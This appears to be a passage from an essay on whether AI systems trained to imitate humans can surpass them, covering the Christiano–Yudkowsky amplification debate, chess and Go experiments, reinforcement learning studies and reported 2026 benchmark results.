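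Christiano agreed that well-meaning people can carry out a harmful program. He hoped to prevent this by starting with weak, harmless agents and adding ability without adding harmful goals. He also thought people who each had only a short time would eventually converge on good enough answers. He thought the disagreement was about how far thinking can be divided, and wanted to settle it with experiments on simple tasks. The experiments so far, such as the shuffling task, used problems that divide perfectly, so they don't settle it.

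Yudkowsky's second objection was that copying somebody exactly is harder than outperforming them. A person is much cleverer than a pocket calculator but couldn't imitate one without pencil and paper. A program that imitated the Go master Shusaku's style well enough to fool scholars would be harder to build than one that beat him. An exact imitator of a thoughtful person would therefore have to be extremely capable, and its designers would need some way to trust it before they could use it to make anything safe. An inexact imitator might lose the qualities that made the person trustworthy. Yudkowsky would accept a copy of Christiano that differed only in being five IQ points duller, but not one whose only merit was that people couldn't tell it from a human.

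Christiano accepted that perfect imitation is implausible but said his scheme doesn't need it. A few years later he argued that language models had made Yudkowsky's pessimism look much less justified, because they imitate people inexactly but do useful work and broadly share people's sense of what one ought to do. A critic answered that this doesn't show whether the hardest kinds of thinking can be split among harmless reasoners. Both points seem right. Inexact imitation has turned out to be far more useful than Yudkowsky's objection suggested, but a helpful chatbot is weak evidence that a tree of reasoners could invent new mathematics.

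Yudkowsky also pointed out that DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo could keep improving because the rules of Go determine who has won. A Go network trained only to reproduce the opinion it would reach after thinking longer would stop improving once more thinking no longer improved its opinions. Christiano agreed that amplification can do no better than letting a person think for as long as she likes, but he considers that enough because he expects people's thinking to get a long way.

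### How an imitator can do better than the people it copies

Researchers usually don't expect an imitator to surpass its demonstrator, according to the survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025). But a model that learns from many people can do better than any one of them. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) describes five ways this could happen.

- People's answers contain random errors, and a model that gives the typical answer avoids many of them.
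- People tend to write about what they know. A model that predicts who would answer a question about soil will sound like a geologist, and on a question about wills it will sound like a lawyer.
- A model can combine what different people know to answer a question that none of them could answer alone.
- A model may have better prior assumptions than people do. If planetary positions follow a cycle that no astronomer has noticed, a model trained on astronomers' records might still learn to predict it.
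- A model may learn people's tacit knowledge and use it in ways they can't. People can recognise a persuasive speech more easily than they can write one, but a computer could generate thousands of speeches and use a model of people's reactions to pick the best.

Suppose one surveyor knows that a tramway on soft ground costs 60 million a kilometre with tunnels and 45 million without. Another knows that a tramway with tunnels costs 60 million on soft ground and 50 million on firm ground. Neither knows the cost without tunnels on firm ground. A model that learns from both can combine their knowledge by starting from 60 million and subtracting 15 million for the tunnels and 10 million for the soft ground, which gives 35 million. This answer is right only if the two effects simply add up, as they do in Cunningham's mathematical model.

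Cunningham distinguishes four senses of "superhuman". A system might have a smaller error than the average person, the average of everybody's answers, or the best single person. The most demanding sense is a smaller error than whoever is best on each question. A system can achieve the first three by removing noise and choosing the right specialist, but the fourth requires better priors, combined knowledge or a new use of tacit knowledge. In 2023 he found little clear evidence of the fourth, partly because many tests treat human answers as correct by definition.

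A model that imitates people can also do worse than they do. If the two surveyors guessed at costs outside their experience and the model averaged their guesses, it could be less accurate even on questions that one of them had answered correctly. The same can happen in any subject where the least knowledgeable people write most of the text.

### Voting, and a chess player better than its teachers

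If three judges are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

or 78.4%. With 101 such judges, the majority would almost never be wrong. But if the three judges always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 70% of the time, and adding more judges doesn't help. Voting can even make things worse. On a question that misleads 60% of judges, the majority of three will be wrong about 65% of the time.

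A language model can take such a vote without anyone organising it, because the probability it learns for each answer reflects how often people chose that answer. Users can have the model answer at random according to these probabilities, or lower a setting called the temperature until it nearly always gives the most likely answer. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Transcendence* that if every expert is equally likely to have answered each question, a perfect imitator that answers at random can't beat the best expert. At a low temperature, it can beat the best expert if the most popular answer is good often enough.

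The researchers tested this with chess. From a database of about a billion online games, they selected games by players below a certain rating and trained a transformer to predict the next move. The model saw only the written moves, not the board or the rules. Trained on players rated up to 1000 and run at a temperature close to zero, it reached a rating of about 1450. Under the usual rating formula, a 1450-rated player would score about 93% against a 1000-rated opponent. A model trained on players rated up to 1300 reached about 1500.

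A model that learned from players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 often resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random blunders, but that the difference between players rated 1500 and 2000 is more than carelessness. Stronger players also varied less in the moves they chose, so a vote had less disagreement to remove. Most of the improvement came from a few positions where a blunder would have been costly. The researchers say their result is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of a human expert.

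Voting could improve the magistrate's copies in the same way. If she answers yes to a close question on seventy mornings out of a hundred, a low temperature makes the model output yes every time, which helps if her noes are mistakes. A low temperature won't correct her consistent errors, such as trusting contractors too readily.

Designers can also choose whose play to imitate. Maia-3, a chess model that copies human play, including its biases, has an input for the player's skill level. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) describes how raising this level shifts computation to later layers of the network. One model can therefore imitate both weak and strong players, and setting the input to the highest level is an easy way to outperform the average player in its training data.

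### Facts that no expert has put together

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested whether a model could do more than remove random errors. They invented many facts about fictional people and places, and had simulated experts write short paragraphs about them. Even when each expert was right about only 20% of the facts, a model trained on a hundred experts completed more than 80% correctly. This result depended on the experts making different mistakes.

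When experts shared misconceptions, voting no longer worked, but the model could still succeed if experts wrote mostly about what they knew. With enough experts, it reached nearly perfect accuracy even though each knew only 1% of the facts.

The hardest test required two facts from different specialties. One expert might know who founded a company and another where that person was born, but neither alone could say where the company's founder was born. The model could state almost all the separate facts but answered only 34% of these questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple guess based on which words tend to occur together. Rewording the training paragraphs in various ways raised accuracy to 37%, and letting the model write out the intermediate fact raised it to over 60%.

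This supports the idea behind the tree, since each written step needed only knowledge that some expert already had. But these questions had just two steps, and the experts' examples showed the model how to combine facts. Abreu and colleagues note that their framework doesn't cover skill discovery, in which a model acquires a skill that none of its sources had. A universal system would need skill discovery, either by the model itself or by the group.

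### Learning from records of the world

Predicting what people write can require knowing more than they do. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives the example of Tycho Brahe, who recorded the position of Mars for years without discovering the laws of its motion. An AI trained to predict the next entry in his notebook would do better if it worked out how planets move, and nothing in the training would limit it to what Brahe understood.

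This is a good argument that imitation has no upper limit in principle, but it applies only where human records also contain data about the world. A model trained on the magistrate's forecasts of tramway costs would learn what she expects, but it could learn more than she knows from records of the actual costs. Cunningham points out that the wording of the question could matter too. A model that has found a hidden pattern in the sky might answer like an ordinary astronomer when asked where Venus will be on 16 June, but predict the true position when asked to continue an observer's log.

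Current methods may not find such laws. If Anyone Builds It mentions studies in which language models trained on orbits failed to apply Newton's mechanics. The page also cites AlphaGo as direct evidence that an AI trained on human data can surpass people. This example is weaker than Brahe's because AlphaGo combined imitation of human games with self-play and search through possible moves.

### The human-data ceiling

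David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading reinforcement learning researchers, argued in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that imitating humans can make an AI competent at many things but is unlikely to make it superhuman in the most important ones.

1. AI companies have used, or will soon have used, most of the human data good enough to improve a strong model.
2. New theorems, technologies and scientific discoveries lie beyond what people know, so existing human data can't contain them.
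3. If people score an AI's proposals before anyone tries them, it can't learn strategies that the people underrate.
4. An AI must therefore learn mainly from its own experience, with rewards that come from the results of its actions.

"Welcome to the Era of Experience" illustrates the limits of imitation with the history of physics. A model that imitated people's reasoning a thousand years ago might have explained the world by reference to God, and one that imitated people 300 years ago would have used Newton's laws. To go further, it would have had to make predictions, run experiments and see what happened. The paper's example of learning from experience is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 human proofs and then generated 100 million more by interacting with a program that checks proofs.

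Go provides the clearest support. In 2017 Silver and colleagues trained the same kind of network in two ways, by imitating strong human players and by self-play alone. The imitator was better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught network was beating it within a day. Chess provides similar evidence. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes a network trained by self-play that, without searching ahead, won all five games against a person rated above 2100. This network differed from Zhang and colleagues' models in size and design as well as training, so the comparison is less direct.

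Silver and Sutton's second step is weaker than it seems. Newton's contemporaries had no data about quantum mechanics either, but their successors discovered it using human judgement, experiments and time. A model that had captured this judgement and could run experiments might also make discoveries beyond its data. Christiano's scheme also goes beyond existing human data, because each new model learns from what a person can do with many helpers. Both replies require the imitator to copy the process of discovery, not just its past results, and nobody has shown that an imitator alone can do this.

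Learning from experience also has limits. A proof checker can check a hundred million proofs, but the council can build its tramway only once and may wait twenty years to find out whether it was a good idea. Even the results won't show how much the council should care about noise in a poor district compared with journey times from a rich one. Reinforcement learning therefore has its greatest advantage where success is quick to measure, and human judgement is harder to replace elsewhere.

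Skill learned by imitation can also be narrow, even when the demonstrator is superhuman. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) examines a network that learned to imitate Stockfish, a superhuman chess engine. The network reached a rating of 2750 at ordinary chess but fell close to amateur level at Chess960, which uses the same rules but shuffles the pieces' starting positions.

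### What reinforcement learning adds

A Go network that starts from random play gets all its skill from reinforcement learning. A language model's gains from reinforcement learning are harder to identify because it has already learned a great deal from human text. In 2025 Yue and colleagues compared language models before and after reinforcement learning by giving them many attempts at each problem. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the original models often solved more of the problems when given hundreds. They concluded that this training mostly made models more likely to use solutions they could already find.

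For example, a model that solves a problem on 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If training raises its success rate to 90%, it looks far more capable on a single attempt but gains little when it has 256. If the training also makes it stop using an unusual method that another problem needs, it will solve fewer problems overall.

Shao and colleagues found further evidence that same year when they rewarded a Qwen model at random for its answers to mathematics problems. The random rewards raised its score by much of the amount that correct rewards did, though they didn't work on most other kinds of model. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so they must have brought out something the model already had.

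Other results support the view that reinforcement learning adds abilities. Liu and colleagues (2025) used a method called ProRL to train a small model for much longer than usual. The trained model solved some kinds of problem that the original model failed however many attempts it had. Critics of Yue and colleagues' test also noted that a model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. Answers to the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would have a 23% chance of including the right one.

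The distinction between adding an ability and bringing out an existing one blurs on long problems. Suppose a problem has ten steps and the original model gets each one right 10% of the time. It would solve the whole problem once in ten billion attempts, so nobody would see it succeed. If training raises the rate to 90% for each step, the model solves the problem 35% of the time. The original model could already do each step some of the time, but for practical purposes the trained model has a new ability.

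### Results in late 2026

AI systems have recently gone well beyond most people in mathematics. In July 2025, the best system scored about 5% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version with 43 problems, then solved the one problem that no AI had solved. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many include proofs that a computer can check, but OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors (The Next Web, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, October 2026).

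ARC-AGI-3 tests something closer to the council's problem. It places a system in unfamiliar interactive puzzles without instructions, and people can solve all of them. The best AI score was about 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software for connecting a model to the puzzles, and 99.9% with other software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context.

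These results are strong evidence against the idea that a system that starts from human text must remain at the level of an ordinary person. They don't show how far imitation alone would go, because leading models learn first from human text and then from reinforcement learning. The skill might come mostly from the text, with reinforcement learning making it reliable, or reinforcement learning might have found methods that appear nowhere in the text. The difference between Astra's two scores also shows how much a model's score can depend on the software around it.

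To separate the effects of imitation and reinforcement learning, researchers would have to repeat the Go experiment with language models. They would train one model by imitation alone and another by both methods, with the same design, a similar amount of computation and the same time to think. They would also have to check where the imitator's examples came from. Recent text on the web includes a great deal of writing by AI systems, and many datasets of worked solutions come from models already trained with reinforcement learning. An imitator that learned from these would copy some discoveries made through reinforcement learning, even without being trained that way itself. Text from before 2020 would avoid most of this problem, but it contains few records of people thinking aloud.
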